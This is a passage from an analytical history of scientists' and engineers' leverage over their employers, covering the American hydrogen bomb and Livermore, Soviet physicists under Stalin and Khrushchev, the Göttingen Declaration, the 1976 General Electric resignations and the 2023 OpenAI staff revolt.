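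Bethe's own refusal lasted less than a year. He had consulted for Los Alamos since 1946, so his refusal had applied only to the Super. After war broke out in Korea in June 1950, he began to work on the hydrogen bomb too, at first hoping to prove that nobody could build one. He also wrote that Soviet resistance to international control had made many wartime colleagues willing to return to weapons work, at least part-time.

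In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked workable, which ended Bethe's hope of proving the bomb impossible. Bethe presented the new plans at a meeting in Princeton that June. The advisory committee, which had opposed an all-out effort in 1949, now supported one.

### Teller and Los Alamos

The most effective refusal of these years was aimed at Teller. Bradbury, the laboratory's director, recalled that his senior staff were willing to work on the hydrogen bomb but would have quit if he had put Teller in charge. He said he would have quit too. The threat was credible, the laboratory needed these people, and they got their way. But they were objecting to a boss rather than a national policy, and their director agreed with them.

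Teller also tried to bargain. In March 1951 he offered to stay at Los Alamos if Bradbury made him head of a separate thermonuclear division, according to *Notes for Chapter Fourteen*, the source notes to the history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. Bradbury told the commission that most of the scientists would rather have Teller remain in Chicago than see the laboratory reorganized to suit him. Teller left that autumn. He wrote to Strauss in 1956 that he "could not decently argue for a second laboratory while staying at Los Alamos". That may well be true, but his explanation omits Bradbury's refusal to give him the job.

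If Teller's explanation is right, he had to leave Los Alamos to argue freely. He became a more effective critic of the laboratory after he left, contrary to Hirschman's worry. The staff who stayed did not miss him much, so his power can't have come from withdrawing his labour.

Teller had made a similar attempt five years earlier. In 1946 he would stay at Los Alamos only if it either took on the Super on a large scale or planned twelve tests of fission bombs a year. Bethe calls these demands plainly unrealistic for a laboratory that had lost most of its senior staff, and Los Alamos did not manage twelve tests in a year until 1951. Teller got neither and left for Chicago. No powerful agency was pressing for a hydrogen bomb at the time, but by 1951 the Air Force and the Joint Committee both wanted faster progress, and Teller could tell them that Los Alamos was too slow.

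### Other buyers inside the government

Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020) reports that David Griggs, the Air Force's chief scientist, invited Teller to join its science board and introduced him to the chairman. Teller also took his case to the Joint Committee and the Defense Department. The advisory committee turned down his proposal for a new laboratory in December 1951. Thomas Murray, one of the five commissioners, was disappointed by the committee's attitude and flew to Berkeley to ask Ernest Lawrence to start the laboratory.

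Lawrence liked the idea. *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker 1993) describes how Lawrence sent Herbert York, a young physicist on his staff, to canvass Teller and other supporters. In February 1952 Lawrence showed Teller around a former naval air station at Livermore, 40 miles from Berkeley. Teller had grander plans but was willing to move there and work under Lawrence.

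By late March the commission had concluded that it would have to build a second laboratory. On 27 May it decided to ask the University of California to do supporting work for the hydrogen bomb, and Livermore opened in September as a branch of Lawrence's Berkeley laboratory. York, not Teller, ran it, starting with 123 people and a projected budget of $600,000. Its first designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, gave such poor yields that critics called them "fizzles". The laboratory still grew to more than a thousand staff and a budget of $14 million by 1954.

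The state kept its monopoly after Livermore opened, because the commission paid for both Livermore and Los Alamos. But other parts of the government, with their own influence and their own reasons to want hydrogen bombs, could now press the commission to hire people it would not otherwise have hired. They acted as rival buyers even though they didn't pay Teller's salary. The commission may also have feared that, if it kept refusing, the Air Force would find a way to set up its own laboratory.

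This kind of competition helped Teller because he was offering what powerful officials already wanted. No agency in Washington was competing to hire physicists who wanted fewer or smaller bombs, or who wanted to stop the hydrogen bomb, so they could not strengthen a more cautious rival by changing employers, as a researcher at a private company can. The State Department was their most likely ally because it had to deal with the diplomatic consequences, but Secretary of State Dean Acheson told Lilienthal in January 1950 that the pressure for a decision was too great to resist.

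### The Soviet test and the Korean War

Teller's departure may have made little difference, and Soviet testing and the Korean War might have produced a second laboratory without him. Hacker, Livermore's own historian, gives this view some support. He calls the usual story, in which Teller and the Air Force opposed Oppenheimer and the commission, partisan and incomplete, and he traces much of Livermore's origin to Lawrence's response to the Soviet test.

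Lawrence had wanted a giant particle accelerator to make tritium and other bomb materials, and construction at Livermore began in June 1950. The machine never ran without trouble, and new uranium finds on the Colorado plateau removed much of the need for it, but the project left the commission with a usable site. Meanwhile, York and others from Berkeley had used Livermore to prepare a successful experiment for a test in the Pacific in May 1951, in which a fission bomb set off a small thermonuclear reaction. Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as chairman, and Oppenheimer later testified that this group of capable young physicists had helped change their minds about a second laboratory.

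The timing suggests that outside events alone were not enough to make the commission approve a second laboratory. The advisory committee rejected Teller's proposal in December 1951, more than two years after the Soviet test and eighteen months into the Korean War. The commission gave way the following spring, after months of lobbying and after receiving Lawrence's cheap and modest plan. Hacker himself writes that by early 1952 the commission could no longer resist the pressure from Teller and the Air Force. Without that pressure, Livermore might have remained a site for accelerators and experiments for some years longer.

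The objection is stronger for the hydrogen bomb itself. Truman had ordered work on it five months before the Korean War and nearly two years before Teller left Los Alamos. In November 1952, two months after Livermore opened, the United States set off its first large thermonuclear explosion with a device that Los Alamos had built.

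## Soviet nuclear physicists, 1945–1968

Soviet physicists had fewer ways to leave state service than the Americans who returned to universities after the war. The universities, the Academy of Sciences and the bomb laboratories all belonged to one state, which rarely let scientists travel abroad. The state needed a bomb badly enough to give physicists money and some personal safety, and the bomb project may also have protected physics from a political purge. But the physicists had almost no control over what the government did with the weapons.

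### Working for Beria

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb his government's highest priority and put the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge. Only two of the nine members of Beria's special committee were scientists: Igor Kurchatov, who directed the research, and Pyotr Kapitsa, a low-temperature physicist. By 1951 the project had more than 600,000 workers, including prisoners, and most of them worked in uranium mining and construction, according to David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018).

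Kapitsa had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years when he visited home in 1934 and Soviet officials told him he could not return to England. Kozhevnikov suggests that they may have been thinking of George Gamow, a physicist who had stayed in the West after a conference the year before (*Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, 1991). Gamow lost his Academy membership and his citizenship. Very few Soviet scientists could travel abroad again until the mid-1950s, a tighter restriction than China has placed on some AI researchers.

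Soviet physicists could sometimes decline to join the nuclear weapons project. Andrei Sakharov, then a young theorist, declined a couple of times before joining its hydrogen bomb research in 1948. Holloway says others refused too, but giving their reasons in public would have been dangerous. A quiet refusal kept a physicist out of weapons work but put no pressure on the government.

Physicists who joined the bomb project had generous funding. Stalin told Kurchatov in January 1946 to spare no expense, and Kurchatov's handwritten notes of the meeting (1946) record an invitation to list everything that would speed up the work. That March the government raised scientists' pay and privileges. Kojevnikov (1996) points out in *President of Stalin's Academy* that scholars in every field, including the humanities, gained status in these years, so the rise was not simply a way to secure the work of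 bomb designers.

The project also sheltered people whom the police distrusted. Yuli Khariton, who ran the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, was Jewish, with a Cambridge doctorate and a mother in Jerusalem. Each nuclear plant had a secret police officer known as "Beria's representative", and one of these officers told Khariton at a banquet how many letters had come in denouncing him, but said he believed none of them. When Party inspectors went after Lev Altshuler, a physicist who had defended genetics, Beria asked Khariton whether he really needed him. Khariton said yes, and Altshuler kept his job.

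Beria's protection of the physicists depended on their success. The physicist Rudolf Peierls wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1995 that officials had a list of scientists to arrest if the bomb tests failed. Holloway doubts the list existed, since nobody has found it, but thinks the story conveys how the scientists understood their position.

The Soviet state kept even useful scientists under surveillance. In December 1957 the KGB chairman sent the Party's Central Committee a top-secret report on Lev Landau, a theorist who had done calculations for the bomb. According to the Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017), the report covered anti-Soviet remarks going back to 1947. Landau stayed free and won a Nobel Prize in 1962.

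### Kapitsa's resignation

On 3 October 1945 Kapitsa wrote to Stalin, complaining that Beria did not respect scientists. He argued that the country would one day have to give scientists the rank the Church's patriarch once held beside the emperor, or they would not always serve it with enthusiasm. "We cannot buy such people", he wrote. "The capitalist America can, but not us." He asked to leave the bomb project, but Stalin did not reply.

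Kapitsa wrote to Stalin again on 25 November. He said that Beria held the conductor's baton but that a conductor should also "understand the score". He wanted to look for a cheaper and quicker route to the bomb instead of copying the Americans. He proposed that administrators' orders should need a scientist's signature, which would have given scientists a veto. He again asked Stalin to release him, because his colleagues on the committee disagreed with him and he had no power to do things his own way. In a postscript he asked Stalin to show Beria the letter.

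Holloway, who reviewed Kapitsa's published letters for The New York Review of Books in 1990, found no moral objection to the bomb in them, although Kapitsa was later rumoured to have refused on principle to build it. Kozhevnikov thinks the resignation may have been a bluff to gain more power over the project. Similar letters had won Kapitsa his own government department for producing oxygen in 1943, but this time Stalin accepted his resignation, in December.

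If it was a bluff, it failed because the project could continue without him. Kurchatov and Khariton were staying, and spies had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, so the government needed original ideas less.

Beria asked to arrest Kapitsa. According to Holloway, Stalin answered, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." A special commission condemned Kapitsa's method of producing oxygen, and in August 1946 he lost the oxygen department and his research institute. Kozhevnikov finds only circumstantial evidence that Beria was behind Kapitsa's fall. Kapitsa carried on with small experiments at his country house and regained the institute in 1955, after Stalin's death and Beria's arrest by his rivals.

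Kapitsa's survival is weak evidence that the government protected physicists it needed, because he had already left the bomb project. Holloway suggests that Stalin may have spared him to show Beria who was in charge, or because he was flattered by Kapitsa's letters. Landau's release before the war is a clearer example. The police arrested him in 1938, and a year later Kapitsa told the government that he needed Landau to explain some experiments with liquid helium. The police released Landau after Kapitsa vouched for his behaviour.

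### The cancelled conference of 1949

Soviet biology suffered badly in these years. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) traces the damage to the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who believed that organisms inherit acquired traits. In August 1948, with Stalin's support, Lysenko proclaimed victory over genetics at a meeting that most of his critics did not attend. A few months later, Time reported that Soviet physicists, whom the government had left alone because it needed a bomb, were now under attack too.

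Some of the attackers were physicists. Professors at Moscow University resented the better-placed physicists of the Academy of Sciences and hoped for a meeting like Lysenko's. Pechenkin (2024), in *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union*, also counts physicists and chemists among the participants in the wider campaign.

Kojevnikov uses archives to reconstruct the preparations for a conference of 600 people, which was to open on 21 March 1949. A committee met 41 times over three months to plan it. The university's physicists searched their colleagues' books for "idealism", the philosophical error of treating reality as dependent on the mind. The draft resolution accused Landau and Abram Ioffe, who had trained many of the bomb physicists, of obsequiousness towards the West. It accused Kapitsa of "cosmopolitanism", a charge that officials at the time used mostly against Jews. Kojevnikov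 thinks the conference would have changed who held power in Soviet physics but not banned any theory.

The conference never met, and physicists traditionally credit Kurchatov with persuading Beria, and perhaps Stalin, that it would disrupt work on the bomb. In one version, Beria asked whether relativity and quantum mechanics should be abandoned, and Kurchatov replied that the bomb depended on both. Holloway accepted the story in *Stalin and the Bomb*, in which Stalin tells Beria to leave the physicists in peace because "we can always shoot them later".

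Kojevnikov found no document showing that Kurchatov's work on the bomb stopped the 1949 physics conference. The Central Committee's Secretariat decided on 9 April to postpone it, and he sees no sign that Beria or Stalin took part. Kurchatov had not yet built a bomb and had no secure standing, and even in private nobody could argue that correct philosophy might harm correct physics. Kojevnikov attributes the postponement to a bureaucratic manoeuvre. The minister of higher education had proposed a new date in May, but the head of the Party's propaganda department recommended a postponement without naming a date. Sergei Vavilov, the Academy's president, had apparently stopped supporting the conference and probably attended the meeting where the Secretariat agreed. By October, officials were recording it as cancelled.

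Vizgin (1999) takes the opposite view in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*. He argues that physicists used their weapons work effectively against ideological pressure throughout the 1940s and 1950s, and so saved physics from the fate of biology.

Kurchatov could have warned Beria in conversation, so the lack of documents does not settle the matter. Kurchatov's unfinished bomb could also support either view, because the first test was only five months away and the government had a good deal to lose from a quarrel among its physicists. But Kojevnikov's account explains the cancellation without Beria, and the traditional story rests on later recollection.

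There is better evidence that the bomb protected individuals. Kojevnikov himself writes that the committee's critics spared those who worked on the bomb. But the draft resolution named Landau, and some speakers accused Igor Tamm, who was already leading research on the hydrogen bomb. The accusations against Tamm did not win enough support, but the committee advised him to criticise others more sharply.

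### The letter against Lysenko

In 1955, two years after Stalin's death, physicists used their secure position to help the biologists. Landau, Tamm, Kapitsa, Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich, another leading bomb designer, backed a memorandum against Lysenko, later known as the *Letter of Three Hundred*. The memorandum contributed to Lysenko's resignation as president of the agricultural academy in 1956. Tamm began lecturing on the structure of DNA that same year. Francis Crick, who helped discover that structure, credited Tamm with helping to free Soviet biology from Lysenko's influence, according to the National Library of Medicine.

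The success was only partial, because Lysenko regained influence under Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's eventual successor, and kept his post at the Institute of Genetics until 1965, the year after Khrushchev fell. By signing, the physicists told Khrushchev what they thought, but he could ignore them and still get his weapons.

### Sakharov and nuclear tests

In March 1954 Kurchatov and several other leading physicists wrote to the Soviet leadership that if weapons production continued, a nuclear war could end life on Earth. The physicists went on building bombs, and by the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had an estimated 40,000.

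Most of the designers believed in the work. Sakharov wrote in 1988 that he and his colleagues had thought it "absolutely necessary" for a balance with the United States. He had been outspoken on other subjects, refusing in 1948 to join the Party and telling a secret police general that he condemned its mass arrests. According to the website sakharov.space, he escaped punishment because he was important to the project.

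In November 1955 the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb of a new design, which Sakharov had helped invent. *Sakharov's turning point* (Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 2014) draws on his memoirs, in which he described the test as a transformative experience. Kurchatov came home saying that nobody could ever use such weapons, and from then on he concentrated on controlled fusion. He was senior enough to change his work without leaving state employment.

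Sakharov stayed in weapons design and campaigned against fallout. He calculated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would kill 10,000 people, because small doses of radiation would cause illness and death over generations (memoirs, quoted on sakharov.space). In 1958 he proposed a way to keep developing weapons without testing them. He wanted designers to change the devices then awaiting tests so that the armed forces could deploy them untested, and the government to invest heavily in computers (memoirs, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2023). The government would also have to drop its rule that the forces could adopt only tested weapons.

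In July 1961 Sakharov tried to dissuade Khrushchev from resuming tests after a pause of more than two years. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* describes him as the only scientist who objected openly. Khrushchev replied that scientists should design the weapons and leave political leaders to decide what to do with them. Sakharov obeyed and led the development of the 50-megaton bomb tested that October. He estimated that a test of that size would kill half a million people.

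Sakharov could have refused to work on nuclear weapons, but that would probably not have stopped the tests, because the Soviet Union had opened a second weapons laboratory in 1955 and no longer depended on one group of designers. In 1962 he tried desperately to prevent a test that he thought had no technical purpose, and he called his failure "the most terrible lesson". Khrushchev nevertheless admired him and called him "a moral crystal among scientists", according to the American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker*.

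### The test ban of 1963

In 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. According to an Atomic Heritage Foundation profile of Sakharov, his concern influenced Khrushchev and contributed to the Soviet decision. If so, a weapons designer with no other possible employer helped change his government's policy.

*Dear Mr. Krushchev* is Adamskii's recollection of how he and other physicists at Sakharov's laboratory pressed for a nuclear test ban that exempted underground tests. According to Sakharov, Adamskii reminded him in 1962 that the West had earlier proposed such an exemption. Sakharov took the idea to the minister in charge of the weapons programme, who passed it on.

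Khrushchev also had his own reasons to sign the partial test ban. The Cuban missile crisis had brought him close to nuclear war in October 1962. Because the ban covered only tests above ground and under water, it did not require foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, which his government had long resisted. The laboratories could also keep testing underground, so the ban restricted the weapons programme far less than a complete halt would have.

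The physicists' suggestion about the test ban was timely, and their standing probably helped it reach Khrushchev. But he could have rejected it without losing anything they controlled, so they had influence without leverage. Teller had succeeded in a similar way in 1952, when powerful officials already wanted the second laboratory he was proposing. Sakharov was usually unsuccessful, and his part in the test ban, though an exception, does not show that he could make Khrushchev accept something Khrushchev opposed.

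### Sakharov's dismissal

In 1968 Sakharov sent abroad an essay on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom, and the New York Times printed it in full. Soviet officials declared him politically unreliable and removed him from secret work.

Sakharov may simply have become easier to replace, twenty years after he started on the hydrogen bomb. But his 1968 essay also put his political criticism before the world, whereas his earlier protests had gone to officials or appeared in scientific journals. Kozhevnikov argues that Kapitsa lasted longer because he kept to science and science policy, while Sakharov openly questioned decisions that the leaders regarded as theirs to make. Kozhevnikov's explanation seems better, since the government had tolerated Sakharov's private objections for years.

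Dismissal left Sakharov free to campaign for human rights. Holloway thinks that his many honours gave him some protection, and that in the 1930s a critic like him would have disappeared at once. In 1980 the government exiled him to Gorky after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan. Kapitsa, by then 86, wrote to the head of the KGB on his behalf. He argued, much as he had for Landau in 1938, that the state should not judge people of great talent by the same standards as everyone else. Mikhail Gorbachev released Sakharov in 1986.

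## Nuclear experts outside the weapons laboratories: West Germany 1957 and General Electric 1976

In April 1957 eighteen West German nuclear scientists publicly opposed their government's plans for atomic weapons. They kept their jobs, whereas Sakharov lost his eleven years later over a public essay. Most of the Germans held secure posts in universities and research institutes. In February 1976 three engineers at General Electric, a private company with competitors, resigned to campaign against nuclear power. Neither group worked in a weapons laboratory.

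### The Göttingen Eighteen

West Germany joined NATO in 1955 and began to build an army, the Bundeswehr. The chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had promised in 1954 that the country would not produce atomic weapons on its own soil, but it could still try to get them elsewhere. Franz Josef Strauß, who became defence minister in October 1956, doubted that the United States would always protect West Germany, and he wanted atomic weapons for the Bundeswehr. *Protest der Physiker* (Lorenz 2011) reports that the government held secret talks with France and Italy that autumn about cooperating on nuclear arms. In December Adenauer told his cabinet that West Germany urgently needed its own tactical (battlefield) atomic weapons.

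The scientists who objected were leaders of their field, including Otto Hahn and Fritz Straßmann, who had discovered nuclear fission, and the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Max Born. All but two of the eighteen had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project. Most now ran institutes or departments at universities or in the Max Planck Society, the country's main organisation for basic research. Public money paid for these posts, but the federal government did not direct the scientists' work and could not easily dismiss them.

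The scientists first tried to bargain in private. On 19 November 1956 they wrote to Strauß and the minister for atomic affairs that none of them would help to produce German atomic weapons, though the government had not yet asked them to. They added that they could not stay silent if the government planned to buy or make such weapons, according to the text Kollert (2000) reprints. The government wanted their silence, and they offered to keep the letter confidential if Strauß gave them a binding assurance that their fears were groundless.

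Strauß met them on 29 January 1957, berated them and threatened them with the law on treason. He then said that the government did not want a national nuclear force, but that NATO's European members needed a large one. Some of the physicists thought the letter had been enough and that they should stay out of politics. Most of them changed their minds after 5 April, when Adenauer told reporters that tactical atomic weapons were "nothing more than a further development of artillery". Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who drafted the scientists' reply, later recalled smiling at the news because he would now get his public declaration.

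The Göttingen Declaration appeared on 12 April. The signers explained that a single tactical weapon could do about as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb, and that they knew of no way to protect large populations from hydrogen bombs. They accepted that mutual fear of hydrogen bombs was helping to keep the peace for the time being, and offered the great powers no advice. But they thought that a small country like West Germany would protect itself best by expressly and voluntarily giving up atomic weapons of every kind. They declared that none of them would take part in making, testing or using such weapons, and promised to keep working for the peaceful use of atomic energy.

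With that promise they gave up their best bargaining position. The government wanted reactors, and several of the eighteen sat on the bodies that advised it about them. It was not asking the scientists to design bombs, as von Weizsäcker and others soon confirmed in public. They could have threatened to stop their reactor work, but they wanted reactors too. Heisenberg had been pressing for a German nuclear programme for years, and a boycott would have hurt their own institutes.

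### Adenauer's response

Strauß called the declaration a "reckless experiment" and accused the professors of doing communism a service. Adenauer said that renouncing atomic weapons was a matter of foreign and military policy and had nothing to do with scientific knowledge. These attacks backfired, and even newspapers that usually supported the government praised the scientists. A federal election was five months away, and according to The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957), both main parties had quickly seen that the issue might rouse a bored electorate. Lorenz thinks that without the press Adenauer would very probably have ignored the professors once his anger had passed.

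Instead Adenauer invited five of the scientists to the chancellery on 17 April. He spoke for three quarters of an hour, and two generals explained the military balance on a map of the world. His spokesman, Felix von Eckardt, then produced a draft joint statement. The scientists won some changes, which enraged Strauß, but the final text left out their view that West Germany would be safest without atomic weapons. The government repeated in the statement that it would produce no atomic weapons and so had no reason to ask the scientists for help. Eckardt added that the Bundeswehr would not receive atomic weapons for the next 18 to 24 months.

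Adenauer's party also looked for a physicist to support it. It would have preferred von Weizsäcker, who declined partly to protect his credibility. Pascual Jordan, who had worked with Born and Heisenberg on the foundations of quantum mechanics, agreed to help. He attacked the declaration in a pamphlet with a print run of 100,000 and described it as a call to "collective suicide". The party gave him a promising place on its list of candidates, and he sat in parliament for four years without making a speech. Jordan could not have done the laboratory work of eighteen scientists, but he gave the government an eminent physicist to quote.

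Adenauer won 50.2% of the vote in September. On 25 March 1958 his majority in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted to equip the Bundeswehr with the most modern weapons for its NATO duties, a phrase that covered nuclear weapons. A protest movement called "Fight Atomic Death" spread across the country that year but did not reverse the decision. The University of Göttingen's *The "Göttingen Manifesto"* links the movement to the declaration. By 1963 the Bundeswehr had short-range missiles that could carry only nuclear warheads. The warheads stayed under American control, and the arrangement required no German bomb designers.

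Before the eighteen issued their declaration, Adenauer had already promised that West Germany would not produce atomic weapons. The country also renounced nuclear weapons by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite the objections of Strauß, who called the treaty a "super-Versailles". Anniversary tributes often credit the eighteen with the fact that West Germany never built a bomb, and Lorenz warns that such tributes can create a myth.

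It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the eighteen scientists' refusal may have made a German bomb look slower and more embarrassing to build, since a national nuclear force would have needed them or people they had trained. Von Weizsäcker said that the aim had been to create an atmosphere in which nobody could seriously consider such a force. But the government never asked them to build a bomb, so it is impossible to know how many would still have refused.

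### The resignations at General Electric

Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh left General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California, on 2 February 1976. They were middle managers aged 38, 38 and 44, according to Time's *The San Jose Three*. Minor was responsible for safety and control systems, and Hubbard had designed control rooms. Bridenbaugh led an industry group that reviewed containment, the structures meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident.

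In his resignation letter, Minor (1976) told his manager that reactors and nuclear weapons endangered all life on the planet. He complained that the industry was playing on employees' fears for their jobs to defeat a ballot measure on nuclear safety. He hoped his decision would make others in the industry stop and think.

The option of joining a competitor gives a scientist leverage over an employer only if the scientist is willing to take it. Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering also built reactors and might have hired the three men, but this gave them little leverage because they objected to the whole industry and wanted it to stop growing.

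They and the company disagreed about how far they had tried to change it from within. They said that they had told their superiors about their doubts, while a company spokesman told Time that they had never mentioned "any broad concern about their work or about nuclear power". The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group that worked with Bridenbaugh, reports in its obituary, *In Memoriam*, that he had tried to get General Electric, the regulator and the reactors' operators to deal with a weakness in the Mark I containment design. He thought nobody had shown that it could withstand the forces of an accident. Both sides could be right if he had complained about that design but not about nuclear power in general.

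The obituary also reports that the three gave up their careers without knowing how they would support their families. They did so by setting up a consulting firm that advised state governments, federal agencies and foreign governments on nuclear power. The firm also advised the makers of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident.

All three also had support outside the company through the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian group that wanted to strengthen human relationships and encourage reverence for life. Another member helped them plan the announcement. Some scientists suspected a political motive for the timing. There clearly was one, since the three said they were leaving to campaign, but that doesn't affect whether their technical criticisms were correct.

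### Testimony to Congress

On 18 February the three testified to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, along with Robert Pollard, an engineer who had just resigned from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. The committee's chairman, Senator John Pastore, had promoted atomic power for two decades but had begun to worry about its technical and economic foundations, according to Ralph Nader's column *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*. The hearings lasted until 4 March, and their published record, *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), runs to nearly 1,800 pages.

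Pollard had worked for the state, but he could resign and criticise it in public, just as the General Electric engineers could criticise their company. The main difference between him and a weapons physicist was that he worked on civilian reactors, which people could argue about openly.

The day before the hearing, the commission's chairman had asked its advisory committee on reactor safety to review the engineers' statements. He wanted to know whether the engineers had raised problems new to the committee, or given any reason to change the rules or research priorities. The committee set up five working groups.

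The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Working Group No. 4* (1976) records a meeting at which a General Electric manager said that the industry's critics had raised not "a single new issue". A colleague then went through the engineers' criticisms. He acknowledged that inspections of twenty plants had found six with cracks in the spargers, the pipes that distribute water inside the reactor, but said that none had failed badly. The company accepted some of the engineers' facts but disputed how much they mattered. The testimony forced it to answer awkward questions in public, but it had plenty of other engineers who could answer them.

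### Proposition 15 and the California laws

The ballot measure, Proposition 15 or the Nuclear Safeguards Initiative, would have curbed the building of new reactors in California. Voters rejected it in June 1976 by about two to one, but the state legislature had passed milder restrictions shortly before the vote. One barred the state from certifying new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level radioactive waste. Another dealt with storage for spent fuel.

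The Committee to Bridge the Gap credits the initiative with the waste law, which is still in force. That is plausible even though the initiative lost, because legislators had a reason to offer voters a more moderate alternative. The engineers' share of the credit is less certain, since the campaign was under way before they resigned and the legislature might well have acted without them. They probably helped most by making the campaign harder to dismiss as uninformed.

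Under the new policy, California turned down the Sundesert plant, its last major nuclear proposal, in 1978, after $100 million had gone into the project. The engineers had campaigned on safety, but only the federal government could regulate the safety of reactors. The Supreme Court upheld the waste law in 1983 because it accepted that the law's purpose was economic.

### Independence and the need for staff

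One explanation for both protests is that scientists who were independent of the state risked little by speaking out. This fits the Germans, who could attack the government and return to their institutes the next day, better than the General Electric engineers, who gave up their jobs before they spoke. The difference in personal sacrifice may help explain why eighteen leading scientists signed in Germany and only three managers left in San Jose.

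Speaking out was easier for the professors than for the engineers, but it is not clear that they achieved much more, so ease of speaking may not be enough to produce leverage. The professors got a promise that mostly repeated an older one and a delay of up to two years in arming the Bundeswehr, but the Bundestag voted for the weapons within a year.

The other explanation, that the state did not need these people enough for their refusal to hurt, fits both cases better. The United States could supply West Germany with warheads, and General Electric could replace three managers, much as Los Alamos had found other physicists when some refused to work on the hydrogen bomb. But this explanation does not show why Adenauer negotiated at all. He did so because he feared losing votes, and California's legislators also acted with a popular vote approaching.

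Both groups therefore got most of their leverage from voters, who might trust a nuclear expert more than a politician. Who employed them mattered more for how freely they could speak than for what they could withhold. Some of that freedom came from their subject matter, because the Germans were explaining facts that they said all experts knew, and the Americans were discussing civilian reactors.

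This kind of leverage can disappear after an election. Adenauer's majority approved the new weapons six months after he won the 1957 election. In California, however, legislators had put their concession into law, so it survived the defeat of Proposition 15.

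## The OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023

General Electric could replace the three engineers who resigned in 1976, but in November 2023 almost all of the roughly 770 employees of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, signed a letter threatening to leave. They wanted the board to reinstate Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and then to resign. Less than two days after the letter was first reported, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

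Much of the evidence about these events comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company, its leaders and Microsoft. A jury rejected his claims in May 2026 because he had brought them too late. The witnesses testified under oath, but several had money or a reputation to protect. The technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, warns that Musk's side had selected them to support his claims.

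### The board's legal power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and Microsoft invested about $13 billion over the next four years. The nonprofit's board still controlled the business. Employees and investors could profit from it but had no vote on who ran it. Microsoft could block a merger or a change in the company's structure, but it had no seat on the board.

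The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, the Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Any four could dismiss the chief executive, and could remove a fellow director without warning.

Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had thought this impossible until several other directors left and most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. When the three outside directors asked him for evidence, he wrote them a 52-page memo. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial that the memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AI. Sutskever got most or all of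 the memo's screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On 16 November he and the three outside directors signed the document that dismissed Altman.

### From Friday to Tuesday

The board told Altman at noon on Friday 17 November that he was fired, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. It also removed Brockman from the board and made Murati interim chief executive. Murati had warned Microsoft only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman was told. By that night Brockman, the head of research Jakub Pachocki and a few other researchers had resigned. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman that they would resign too.

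On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to employ anyone who left OpenAI. According to GeekWire, by that evening they had the papers ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. OpenAI's directors were looking for another way to end the crisis, and Sutskever recalled that they spoke to the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

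Altman spent the weekend negotiating with the board, but on Sunday it chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief executive. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that his company would hire Altman, Brockman and members of their team. The staff letter, which became public on Monday morning, said that Microsoft had jobs for every OpenAI employee.

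The number of signatures grew all day. An early version of a WIRED report, excerpted by Slashdot, gave 490. By late afternoon the updated report, *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, put the total at 738. A Financial Times report, carried by the Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023), gave 747 by the end of the day. Murati had signed first. Sutskever, who was still on the board, also signed the demand for its resignation after publicly apologising for his part in the dismissal.

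The other three directors held out through Monday. On Tuesday they agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive, though without his seat on the board. Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on a new board, and the other directors left. Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Taylor later testified that the old board had technically appointed the new one, which means the directors never lost their legal power.

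### Why the threat was credible

Microsoft could take OpenAI's whole staff, whereas employees who resign in protest usually scatter because few employers want all of them at once. It already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied the supercomputers that OpenAI used, so the employees could have resumed much of their work with the same colleagues. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of hiring them at roughly $25 billion, including compensation for unvested equity. This averages about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, although the most senior people would presumably have received far more.

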